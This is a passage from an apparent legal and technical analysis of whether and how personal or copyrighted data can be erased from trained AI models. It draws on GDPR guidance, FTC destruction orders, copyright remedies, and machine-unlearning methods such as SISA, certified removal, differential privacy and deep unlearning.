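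The measure that OpenAI described for future models has become a common answer to erasure requests. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes that privacy teams generally delete the source data everywhere it is stored and exclude the person from future training, fine-tuning and feedback, but do not retrain models that have already learned from the data.

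Kota attaches three conditions: the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model does not memorise or leak the data. If any condition fails, the company should reconsider refreshing the model early. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested this position, but argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, while machine unlearning is not yet reliable enough for compliance.

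The comparison is fair for the shop's record about Lindqvist, which has a customer number, but less convincing for the web. A developer can check whether a listed page is absent from the next dataset, but not whether its list includes every page that relates to her, and the five pages without her name are easy to miss. Kota also argues that one person's influence is already diluted across billions of parameters. Dilution doesn't rule out recall, as the extraction of *Harry Potter* from a model with 70 billion parameters showed, so the third condition matters most.

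A complaint that the Irish authority closed in 2025 shows how narrow the exclusion can be. A person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets and later objected to the use of their data for training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data have no index of people, and that it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but would not find everything about the person that way. It searched for the person's email address and found nothing, then promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

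The Data Protection Commission treated the matter as settled because the complainant did not answer its last letter. It made no ruling, so the outcome is weak evidence of how it would decide a contested case. A promise of this kind would give Lindqvist almost nothing unless the pages about her bankruptcy include her email address.

Data protection authorities have examined erasure closely but have hardly considered how it applies to AI models. In 2025, 32 authorities asked controllers how they handle erasure requests, and 764 controllers answered. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists seven recurring problems, such as missing procedures, poor staff training and unclear retention periods, but none concerns trained models. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of AI supervision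 in Ireland, has a section on the right to object but none on erasure.

Two of the seven problems are roughly comparable to erasing data from a model. The first concerns back-ups. The EDPB accepts that changing a back-up may be unwise, as long as the controller keeps track of erasure requests and applies them when it restores the system. Kota's practice is similar in that it leaves the old version alone and applies the request to the next one. But a back-up normally sits unused, while a model answers questions every day, so the EDPB's tolerance for back-ups only weakly supports leaving a model unchanged. The second problem is that some controllers "anonymise" data by masking part of them or replacing names with codes, which the EDPB does not accept as deletion. Much the same criticism applies to an output filter.

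### The files in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The best-known American copyright settlement about AI training also concerns files. A group of authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the authors' books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies of them, within 30 days after final judgment, except for anything the law requires it to preserve.

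The settlement identifies files by their source. Anthropic may keep a scan of a novel it bought in a shop while destroying a pirated file of the same novel. The terms don't require any change to a model. They leave claims about outputs open, so an author could still sue if a model reproduces their book.

A similar settlement over the lyric would remove the pages that came from a pirate site but leave the licensed page, the fan posts and the model unchanged. The money might matter more to the rights holder than the deletion, as it probably did in *Bartz*.

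### FTC orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a much larger unit, the whole model. In several settlements, it has required companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. Three of the orders show how the FTC words this requirement.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
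|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app, Ever, misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without valid parental consent | Any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" personal information collected from children through the Kurbo programme |
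| Rite Aid (2023) | The pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly marked customers as shoplifters | Photos and videos from the system, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" |

Everalbum also had to delete the *face embeddings* (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly agreed to their use. The order therefore covered the photo, the numbers computed from it and the model trained with it, whereas most European practice covers only the photo.

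The words "in whole or in part" mean that whether a model is covered depends on what it was trained on. The FTC doesn't have to show that the model memorised a face or that anyone can extract one. A company with good training records can work out which models are covered, and anyone can understand what destroying them involves. This avoids most of the measurement problems in the book studies, where results changed with the length of the prompt.

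The test's drawback is that it has no lower limit. Taken literally, it would require a developer to destroy a model over one child's record among millions of others. That was tolerable for a photo app or a chain of pharmacies, whose systems had a narrow purpose and limited data. None of the three orders concerned a general-purpose language model. If a regulator applied the Kurbo wording to Lindqvist's record at the shop, the developer would have to destroy the entire model.

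The orders also have a different purpose from Article 17. They responded to alleged misconduct by a company, not to an individual's request. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, explained the Everalbum order as making the company forfeit the fruits of its deception. On that reasoning, the company should lose the whole model even if the model contains no personal data. Deleting a whole model is far too blunt a way to erase one person's data, so the FTC's orders don't show that American law has solved the erasure problem.

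### Destruction under copyright law

American copyright law has its own destruction remedy. Under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, a court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. The order can also cover the equipment used to make them: plates, moulds, masters and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". (Phonorecords are objects that hold sound recordings, such as discs.)

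A rights holder can therefore make two arguments against a model. If the model has memorised the lyric, it may itself be an infringing copy. If a court rejects that view, the rights holder could still argue that the model is an article for making infringing copies, like a printing plate, though a plate usually prints only one work. The *New York Times* asked for this remedy in its 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, requesting the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporate its works.

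Under section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so a judge can refuse if the harm would be out of proportion. The phrase "other reasonable disposition" seems to allow a smaller remedy, such as retraining the model without the work or removing the work by machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, compares unlearning to restitution, in which a court makes a wrongdoer give back what it took, but reports that unlearning has not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions. A judge who wanted to order it would also have to define success, and section 503 provides no standard for that.

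### Can a person demand retraining?

The French guidance is the most detailed attempt so far to apply individual rights to a model. CNIL treats requests about the training data separately from requests about the model, and asks controllers to tell people which of the two they have answered.

The first obstacle to erasing a person's data from a model is finding the person in it. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. Under Article 12(2), such a controller may refuse a request only if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person. The person can then supply more information and try again.

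CNIL sets out a procedure for this. Lindqvist could send the developer the addresses of the pages about her, or the prompts that made the model mention her bankruptcy. If the developer still has its training data, it can first search it for information about her, then test whether the model has retained what it finds, for instance by entering the start of an article and checking whether the model continues it. It should also check that the bankruptcy statement doesn't come from a web search. If the test shows that the model has retained the information, the developer confirms this and gives her examples of the outputs. If the test doesn't show this but the developer can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

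This procedure is sensible, and it narrows the loophole that worried Grasshoff and colleagues, because saying only "we cannot find you" would not be enough. But it leaves much of the work to the person with the least access to the model. CNIL also says that a controller that cannot identify people need not keep training data just to handle requests. A developer that deletes its dataset to protect privacy loses its best means of finding Lindqvist and can no longer retrain on the same data without her.

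The second obstacle is cost. CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy, but it weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the developer's freedom to conduct a business. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model trained on many public sources. Because retraining is very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received to settle a claim. The controller must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer had not objected to the training.

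Juliussen, Rui and Johansen conclude the opposite in *Algorithms that forget* (2023). Grasshoff and colleagues quote them as saying that full retraining is the only current unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that a request for retraining therefore has a legal basis in Article 17 and the controller should carry it out.

The wording of Article 17 supports them, since it makes no allowance for the cost of erasing data that the controller itself holds. CNIL bases its allowance on the right to object. It says that the right to erasure of data in a model mostly follows from that right, and a controller can defeat some objections with compelling legitimate grounds. This reasoning works if Lindqvist merely objects to lawful training. It is much weaker if the developer processed her data unlawfully, because erasure on that ground doesn't involve weighing the developer's reasons against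 her interests. The developer would then have to rely on proportionality as a general principle of EU law, and it is uncertain how far the Court of Justice would allow that.

The technical half of the argument is weaker. Other methods can match the result of retraining, at least for models designed with them in mind. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the training examples that the developer leaves out, so retraining gives Lindqvist what she wants only if someone has first found all the pages about the bankruptcy. If the developer removes the shop's record but keeps the thirty articles, the new model may describe the bankruptcy as readily as the old one.

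Retraining is also easier to justify if requests are handled in batches. If retraining costs $50 million, spending that on one request is hard to defend. If 10,000 people have asked, the cost is $5,000 each. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the extra cost is mostly that of finding and removing their data. CNIL allows periodic retraining for this reason. The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond, or three in complex cases, and CNIL suggests using a filter until the next training run.

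This seems the most defensible position for now, provided the developer retrains and then retires the old model. Without a date for both, "temporary" suppression can last as long as the model does. CNIL treats its tolerance as provisional and warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse.

### Copies and fine-tuned versions held by others

Even a perfect erasure changes only the copy the developer edits. Other companies may have the original model, a fine-tuned version or a merge with another model. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives *models in the dark* because companies in a chain of derivatives rarely know anyone more than one step away.

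The original developer's duties depend on how it released the model. If it offers the model only as an online service, it needs to replace only one copy. If it gave the model to particular customers, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL would also have it supply an updated version and, if necessary, bind customers by contract to use only that version. If it published the model, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, so Meta could not reach them all. Grasshoff and colleagues find no comparable duty for the correction of false data in a published model.

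A duty to inform others does not include the power to delete their copies. Anyone who holds a model that contains personal data may be a controller with their own duty to erase, but Lindqvist would first have to find out that they exist. Copyright presents a similar difficulty, because a judgment against the developer does not by itself oblige other people to delete copies they have downloaded. The rights holder may have to sue again in another country under another law.

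The Rite Aid order dealt with this more directly by requiring the company to identify the third parties, apart from government bodies, that had received the photos or anything derived from them, and instruct them to delete the material. A pharmacy chain can do that because it knows its suppliers, and a developer with business customers could do it too. If a model is on a public website, the developer can realistically only withdraw the old version and publish a notice.

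It can also be unclear whether a fine-tuned model still holds the original data. If a company has fine-tuned a developer's model to answer legal questions, updating the original does not remove the data from the company's version, and the company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the updated model. The FTC's definition covers the company's version because it was derived from the original, even if it can no longer reproduce any of the original data. Under the EDPB's test, someone would have to examine that version separately, and it might turn out to be anonymous. The FTC's approach is easier to apply when records of a model's origin exist, but it treats a model that has lost the data the same as one that still reproduces it. The EDPB's test avoids this problem but requires a new investigation of every derived model.

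Sending out updates can also expose the data they are meant to remove. Grasshoff and colleagues point to attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning, some of which have recovered the removed data with high confidence. Someone who kept the old version of a public model could compare it with the new one, and the difference might identify Lindqvist.

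## Can the duty be stated in training examples?

Retraining from scratch, the remedy that Juliussen, Rui and Johansen derive from Article 17, operates on training examples, as do most unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee. The developer names a *forget set*, the examples to remove, and a proof relates the resulting model to one retrained without them. The training example is therefore an attractive unit for a legal duty, because success is precisely defined.

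### Exact unlearning

Training involves chance. The computer starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same documents produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probability distributions over models instead of single models. *Exact unlearning* requires the two distributions to be identical:

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = P[A(D∖F) ∈ S], for every set S of possible models

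D is the full training data, F is the forget set, and D∖F is D without F. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes A(D), D and F as inputs. P is the probability over all random choices. Suppose S contains every model that answers "yes" when asked whether Mara Lindqvist went bankrupt. If 1% of retraining runs would produce such a model, exactly 1% of unlearning runs must too.

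If the remaining data still reveal the bankruptcy, both figures might be 90%, because exact unlearning limits only the influence of the listed examples.

### Certified removal

*Certified removal* relaxes the equality. The unlearned and the retrained model may differ, but only by a stated amount:

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

P[A(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

Both lines must hold for every S. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which a probability may change. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so an outcome with a 1% chance after retraining has at most about a 1.1% chance after unlearning. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, ideally far below one in a million. If ε and δ are both zero, certified removal becomes exact unlearning.

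Bourtoule and colleagues describe an early method by Guo and others. The method estimates in a single step how the best parameters would shift if the examples were absent, then adds random noise to hide the small remaining error. The noise only works if someone can prove how large that error might be. This is possible for simple models, whose loss has a single lowest point, but much harder for large neural networks, because their loss has many low points.

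### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues avoid estimating a page's influence by restricting where it can go. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Split the training data into separate *shards*, say 20, so that each example is in only one.
2. Train one model on each shard in isolation, without exchanging any updates between models.
3. Divide each shard into *slices*, say 50. Add them to the training one at a time, and save the parameters before each new slice.
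4. To answer a query, run all 20 models and combine their predictions by majority vote or by averaging.
5. To remove an example, find its shard and slice, load the parameters saved just before that slice, and continue training from there without the example.

The guarantee is exact because the other 19 models were not trained on the example. For a single request, using 20 shards makes retraining about 20 times faster, or about 510 times faster in the best case, where the example is in the last slice.

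In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

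### From one page to one person

These speed-ups are for single examples, and Lindqvist's thirty named pages are thirty examples. If the developer places them in the 20 shards at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)³⁰, or about 21%. The expected number of affected shards is:

20 × (1 − (19/20)³⁰) ≈ 15.7

About 16 of the 20 models therefore need retraining for one person. The saved slices reduce the total work to roughly 60% of a full training run, assuming that time is proportional to the data processed. The song lyric's 501 pages would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is below three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, the limit is 60 requests, which two people with thirty pages each would reach.

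Using more shards would reduce the share of models affected. With 1,000 shards, thirty pages affect only about 30 models, but each model has learned from a thousandth of the data. A developer could also put all of one person's pages in the same shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where a developer can predict which data people will want removed. For web text, however, the developer would have to find every page about Lindqvist before training, and a page that mentions ten people would belong in ten different shards.

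Certified removal has a similar problem. If each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to 1.105, thirty removals in a row can change it by up to 1.105³⁰, or about 20, so ε rises from 0.1 to 3.0. An outcome with a 1% chance after retraining could then have a 20% chance after unlearning, and δ grows as well. For the lyric, ε would reach 50.1, which allows a factor of about 6 × 10²¹, too large for the guarantee to be of any practical use.

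This is a worst-case bound, and thirty unrelated pages would probably have a much smaller combined effect. But Lindqvist's pages all make the same answer more likely, so it would be unwise to assume their effects cancel out. A developer can instead certify the removal of all thirty together, or aim for an ε of about 0.003 per page so that the total stays at 0.1. Either choice generally requires more noise or more retraining. The guarantee also has to cover a person rather than a single page, so someone has to know which pages belong to that person.

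### VaultGemma's privacy unit

The same problem appears in VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. It was at the time the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. Each training step limited how far any one sequence of text could move the parameters, then added random noise. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

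Differential privacy uses the same kind of inequality as certified removal, but it compares training with a sequence to training without it. A developer could therefore claim to have met a deletion request for one sequence before anyone made it. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this argument because the sequence keeps some influence whenever ε is above zero, and at zero the model could not learn at all. The approach fits the EDPB's anonymity test, which tolerates an insignificant likelihood of extraction, better than it fits a duty to erase particular data. Even under that test, VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is not negligible, since it allows the probability of a training outcome to differ by a factor of about 7.4 depending on whether the sequence was included.

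Sequences don't correspond one-to-one with documents or people. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repetition as a separate unit, so one article about Lindqvist might count seven times or more. Under the standard rule for extending the guarantee to groups, δ exceeds 1 after about a dozen sequences, and the inequality is then true whatever the model does.

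Google's *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) explains that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide information found in many sequences. The paper recommends protection per user where the developer can clearly match data to users. Yet Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page lists the per-sequence guarantee under the heading "Helps ensure privacy compliance". That heading might be fair for the shop's record, provided the record fits in one sequence and the developer used it once, but it would be misleading for a bankruptcy that appears on thirty pages.

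The extraction tests show a similar difference between rare and repeated text. Google tested about a million samples from the training data and detected no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt and 9.8% within five attempts. The first-attempt figure was 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for a larger Gemma model without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but so many 50-token matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

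They also asked the model 200 times for the contact details of people with common first names, and twice got details that matched a real person. This is much weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because nothing shows that the model learned those details from a particular document.

The protection also makes the model less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

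### When removing examples does too little or too much

Even if developers could remove training examples perfectly and without effort, they would still have to decide which ones to remove. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this choice is often arbitrary. The paper avoids the term "exact unlearning" because it suggests that a method can remove anything exactly. The methods usually given that name remove items that someone can point to in the training data, but people often object to something the model has inferred from many items. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody may know which records a model learned a fact from, so a forget set (the examples chosen for removal) that is easy to assemble can omit some of them.

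Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but they do include people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World. The model still generates a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for "Mickey Mouse". In the lyric case, the reviews and fan posts could have the same effect as those photographs.

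A model can also infer facts about a person by combining what it learned about other people with what a user types. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about many patients and infers someone's health from the address and other details in a prompt. In Lindqvist's case, even after all thirty-six items about her were removed, a user could enter her town, trade and the year, and the model might conclude from general knowledge about failed businesses that she went bankrupt.

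A longer list can remove too much. To stop a model from producing Spider-Man, a developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but would also lose a great deal that nobody objected to. For photographs of a person, someone has to decide whether to include family pictures or pictures with the person in the background. The same question arises for a long article on the town's economy that mentions Lindqvist in one sentence, because removing the article would also remove what it says about everyone else.

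These difficulties also make retraining weaker evidence of what caused a model's output. A developer accused of copying the lyric might train a second model without the licensed page, show that it still reproduces the chorus, and argue that the page was not responsible. Bogen and colleagues consider this reasoning flawed because other copies and quotations remain in the data. If the second model doesn't reproduce the chorus, that doesn't prove the page was responsible either, because the difference may come from the randomness of training.

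The training example is a good unit when the complaint is about the data used in training. If the shop had no right to pass on Lindqvist's record, the wrong is the use of that record, and retraining the model without it ends that use, whatever the model outputs about her afterwards. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about people who never consented to the use of their data.

### What a deletion can reveal

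Removing examples can expose other people. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median, the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose five people report salaries of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand euros, and a website publishes the median, 30. The person who earns 50 then asks for deletion. The website recalculates the median exactly from the remaining four salaries and, using the paper's rule for even-length lists, publishes the lower middle value, 20, which is the salary of someone who did not request deletion.

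Because publishing an exact median could be considered careless anyway, Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result. They construct a task that a developer can perform once with differential privacy. But if the developer retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost all the others just by requesting deletions one at a time and looking at each new result. The task is artificial, and nobody has demonstrated the same effect in a large language model. Still, the theorem shows that matching retraining does not automatically protect everyone. It also gives developers another reason to handle deletion requests in batches, since publishing fewer versions gives an attacker fewer results to compare.

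The person who requests deletion is also at risk. If a website publishes the total of all salaries before and after one person leaves, the difference is that person's salary. The attacks that Grasshoff and colleagues describe compare two versions of a model in a similar way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, show that an attacker may not need the old version. Using only the new version of a small image classifier, they could often tell which whole category of images a developer had removed. A category of images is much larger than one person's data, so this result doesn't transfer directly to Lindqvist.

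*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) provides closer evidence, from language models. It tested eleven approximate methods on a benchmark about invented authors. The models' answers about the removed authors were clearly distinguishable from other answers after four of the methods, and partly distinguishable after three more. An odd answer about Lindqvist could similarly suggest that she had asked to be forgotten.

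### Definitions that start from the law

The definitions so far take retraining as the ideal. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) starts instead from the idea that a person might expect deletion to leave no trace. It compares a real world, in which a person gives data to an organisation and later has the data deleted, with an ideal world, in which the same person never contacts the organisation. An organisation is *deletion-compliant* if everything in its memory and everything other people have seen in their dealings with it, taken together, have nearly the same probability distribution in both worlds.

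This requires more than retraining a model. The organisation has to track where it uses each person's data, because otherwise it can't delete that data. It also has to remove indirect traces, such as a gap on a disk that shows the size of a deleted file. In the strict version, it can't share the data with anyone, because it couldn't undo that later. Garg and colleagues describe a looser version in which the organisation may share data if it makes reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests, much as Article 17(2) requires. They assume the organisation is honest, and note that nobody can generally prove it kept no secret copy.

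The strict version would have prevented the shop from giving Lindqvist's record to the developer. It would also be hard for almost any public chatbot to meet, because once the model has given an answer that depended noticeably on someone's data, other people have seen something they wouldn't have seen in the ideal world, and retraining can't change that. Cohen and colleagues object that the definition even rules out a public noticeboard from which people can remove their own messages.

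Later definitions relax this requirement. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) separates deletion from secrecy. Others may know that the data existed, as long as the organisation itself forgets them. Cohen and colleagues explain that, under this definition, one must be able to reconstruct what remains in the organisation's memory from what everybody else has seen.

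Cohen and colleagues proposed *deletion-as-control* in 2023. It compares the organisation's memory with what that memory would contain if the person had given the organisation nothing but everyone else had acted as if the person had. If Lindqvist posts a review on the shop's website and another customer quotes it, the shop must delete her review but may keep the quotation. This seems closer to ordinary expectations than Garg and colleagues' strict version. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues added a definition that protects the people who remain.

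| Definition | What it compares or limits | Does perfect retraining satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning | The distribution of models after unlearning and after retraining | Yes |
| Certified removal | The same distributions, within ε and δ | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | The organisation's memory and what others have seen, against a world without the person | Not if others have already seen results that depended on the data |
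| Godin and Lamontagne | The organisation's memory, against what others have seen | Yes, if the organisation keeps nothing else about the data |
| Deletion-as-control | The organisation's memory, against a world in which it never received the data | Yes, on the same condition |
| Cohen and colleagues | What an attacker learns about people whose data remain | Not always |

To meet the condition about keeping nothing else, a developer that retrains a SISA model must also destroy the older saved parameters that were trained on the deleted page, along with any logs and stored answers that depend on the page. A duty that applies only to the current model would not cover these.

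Definitions based on what a person contributed have a further limitation in Lindqvist's case. Garg and colleagues' version requires the person to request deletion of everything she sent to the organisation and nothing else. But newspapers and other websites published the thirty pages. In the ideal world they would still publish them, and the developer would still collect them. The definition is therefore closer to California's right to delete data collected "from the consumer" than to the GDPR, which covers information about a person whoever supplied it.

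### How far certified methods reach in 2026

No exact or certified method is yet practical for removing arbitrary pages from an existing large language model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models and SISA's overhead prohibitive. Tiwary and colleagues use a retrained model only for comparison and call it impractical for actual use. Bogen and colleagues add that developers must plan for methods like SISA before training. Developers cannot make a finished model such as Llama 3 405B compatible with them afterwards.

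*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that methods given only the model and the examples to forget can't always come close to the result of retraining on the remaining data. For example, a model that stores only the smallest number in its training data would store 5 whether it was trained on 5, 6 and 100 or on 5, 90 and 100. Removing the 5 should change the stored number to 6 in the first case and 90 in the second, but the two models are identical, so a method given only the model and the 5 can't tell which result is correct.

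The remedy is for the model to store more information about its training data. For a similar simple learner, Radić and colleagues show that supporting the removal of up to m examples takes on the order of m times as much of this information as ordinary training keeps. A model built to support removal would thus have to store more about people's data until they asked for it to be removed, which conflicts with the privacy aim. The result is especially awkward for companies that have downloaded a model, because they rarely have its training data. Even if the original developer sent them Lindqvist's pages, they might be unable to work out what retraining would have produced.

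Developers can certify deletion from small parts of large models. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a language model with 3 billion parameters fixed and train only a simple final layer on top of it. The layer's parameters θ solve the equation Hθ = B, where H and B are essentially sums over the training examples. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its contribution from both sums and solves the equation again, which gives the same result as retraining the layer without that example.

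Even here, the released model may not match the proof, because computers round numbers and the stored sums drift from the true ones after many deletions. Zhao and colleagues found that a layer can solve the stored equation exactly and still be further from the retrained version than the certificate allows. Their system calculates an upper limit on that distance and approves a release only if the limit is within the tolerance set in advance.

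This would suit a company that trains such a layer on its own customer records and wants to delete one of them. It wouldn't remove what the fixed part learned earlier. If Lindqvist's pages were in the original training data, the certificate for the final layer could be correct while the 3 billion parameters beneath it still stored information about the bankruptcy.

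## Can the duty be stated in facts, concepts or capabilities?

A developer who cannot find every training page that mentions Lindqvist's bankruptcy can instead try to remove the model's knowledge of it. Engineers describe what the model should no longer know, then change its existing parameters until it stops producing that information. They avoid searching for training examples, but they lose the standard of success that retraining provided. Xu and colleagues point out that this kind of request needs its own definition of the target and its own reference for judging the result.

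### How engineers target knowledge

The most common approach is to train the model against a set of texts about the target. Researchers still call this a forget set, although the texts may never have been in the training data. Gradient ascent is the plainest method. With two safeguards added, it lowers this quantity:

J(θ) = −λ_f · L_forget(θ) + λ_r · L_retain(θ) + γ · Ω(θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the list of parameters and θ₀ is their values before unlearning. L_forget is the average loss on the forget set, and L_retain is the average loss on a sample of other text. Ω measures how far the parameters have moved from θ₀, and the engineer chooses the weights λ_f, λ_r and γ. Because of the minus sign, lowering J raises the loss on the forget set, while the other two terms keep the loss on other text low and the parameters close to θ₀.

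Suppose the forget set contains "Mara Lindqvist went bankrupt" and the model gives the last word a probability of 0.5. Its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering J long after the model has stopped producing the word, and the damage spreads to other text. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) uses a forget term that flattens out once the text is much less likely than it was in the original model.

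Other methods change the model's internals. RMU, a steering method, changes a layer so that text about the target produces activations that point in a random direction. Editing methods change the value that a layer returns for the key that represents a person, although nobody can be sure the fact is stored there. Refusal training teaches the model to say it doesn't know.

Someone also has to write the forget set. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) prompted the model itself to write descriptions of the person. Gradient ascent on these descriptions removed about as much knowledge from Llama 3 8B as gradient ascent on Wikipedia text about the same people, and it did less damage to related knowledge. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a similar prompt to get a numbered list of everything the model remembers about a name, including less common details. This would spare Lindqvist the search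 for web pages. But the model may invent some items when the person is obscure, even if the prompt forbids it, and it may leave out facts that only a different question brings up.

### A fact and whatever implies it

Erasing one fact sounds like the narrowest possible request. In an example by Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a model no longer states that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. It still states that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, so anyone can work out the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore define *deep unlearning* of a fact k by this condition:

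k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

K is everything the model knew, U is the set of facts the method removed, and R is a set of inference rules. Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under R, and it must not contain k.

Lindqvist's five unnamed pages can form such a chain. Suppose she was a bookbinder, and the model has learned these facts:

1. Lindqvist ran a bindery in the town (from the thirty pages that name her).
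2. The town had only one bindery (from the first unnamed page).
3. That bindery closed in 1999 (from the second and third).
4. The owner of the only business that closed in the town in 1999 went bankrupt (from the fourth and fifth).

If the developer removes only the statement that Lindqvist went bankrupt, these four facts still imply it. Also removing any one of them prevents the inference. The fact is a better unit than the training example here, because removing fact 3 deals with both pages that state it, while deleting one page leaves the other. But none of the four facts is damaging by itself, since fact 1 is how customers knew her and the others are local history. Removing any one of them satisfies the definition, which gives no reason to choose one over another.

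A second chain, perhaps through a business partner, would need another cut. Wu and colleagues found that removing one fact can require removing more than ten others, and that there are often several sets to choose from. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, trained four models on them, and tried to remove 55 of the relationships one at a time. No method removed 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% of the rest. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the rest. The methods damaged family relationships, which were closer to the target, more than birthplaces or jobs.

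Those models are now old and small. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on two models of about 30 billion parameters, using facts from *Harry Potter* such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. Their software searches the model for chains that support each of 100 target facts. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain it has found, it then selects the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence. The table shows the results with NPO. The first score ranges from 0 (the supporting chains are as strong as before) to 1 (all are broken).

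| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken | Answers on neighbouring facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.79 | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 64.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 77.7% | 88.2% |
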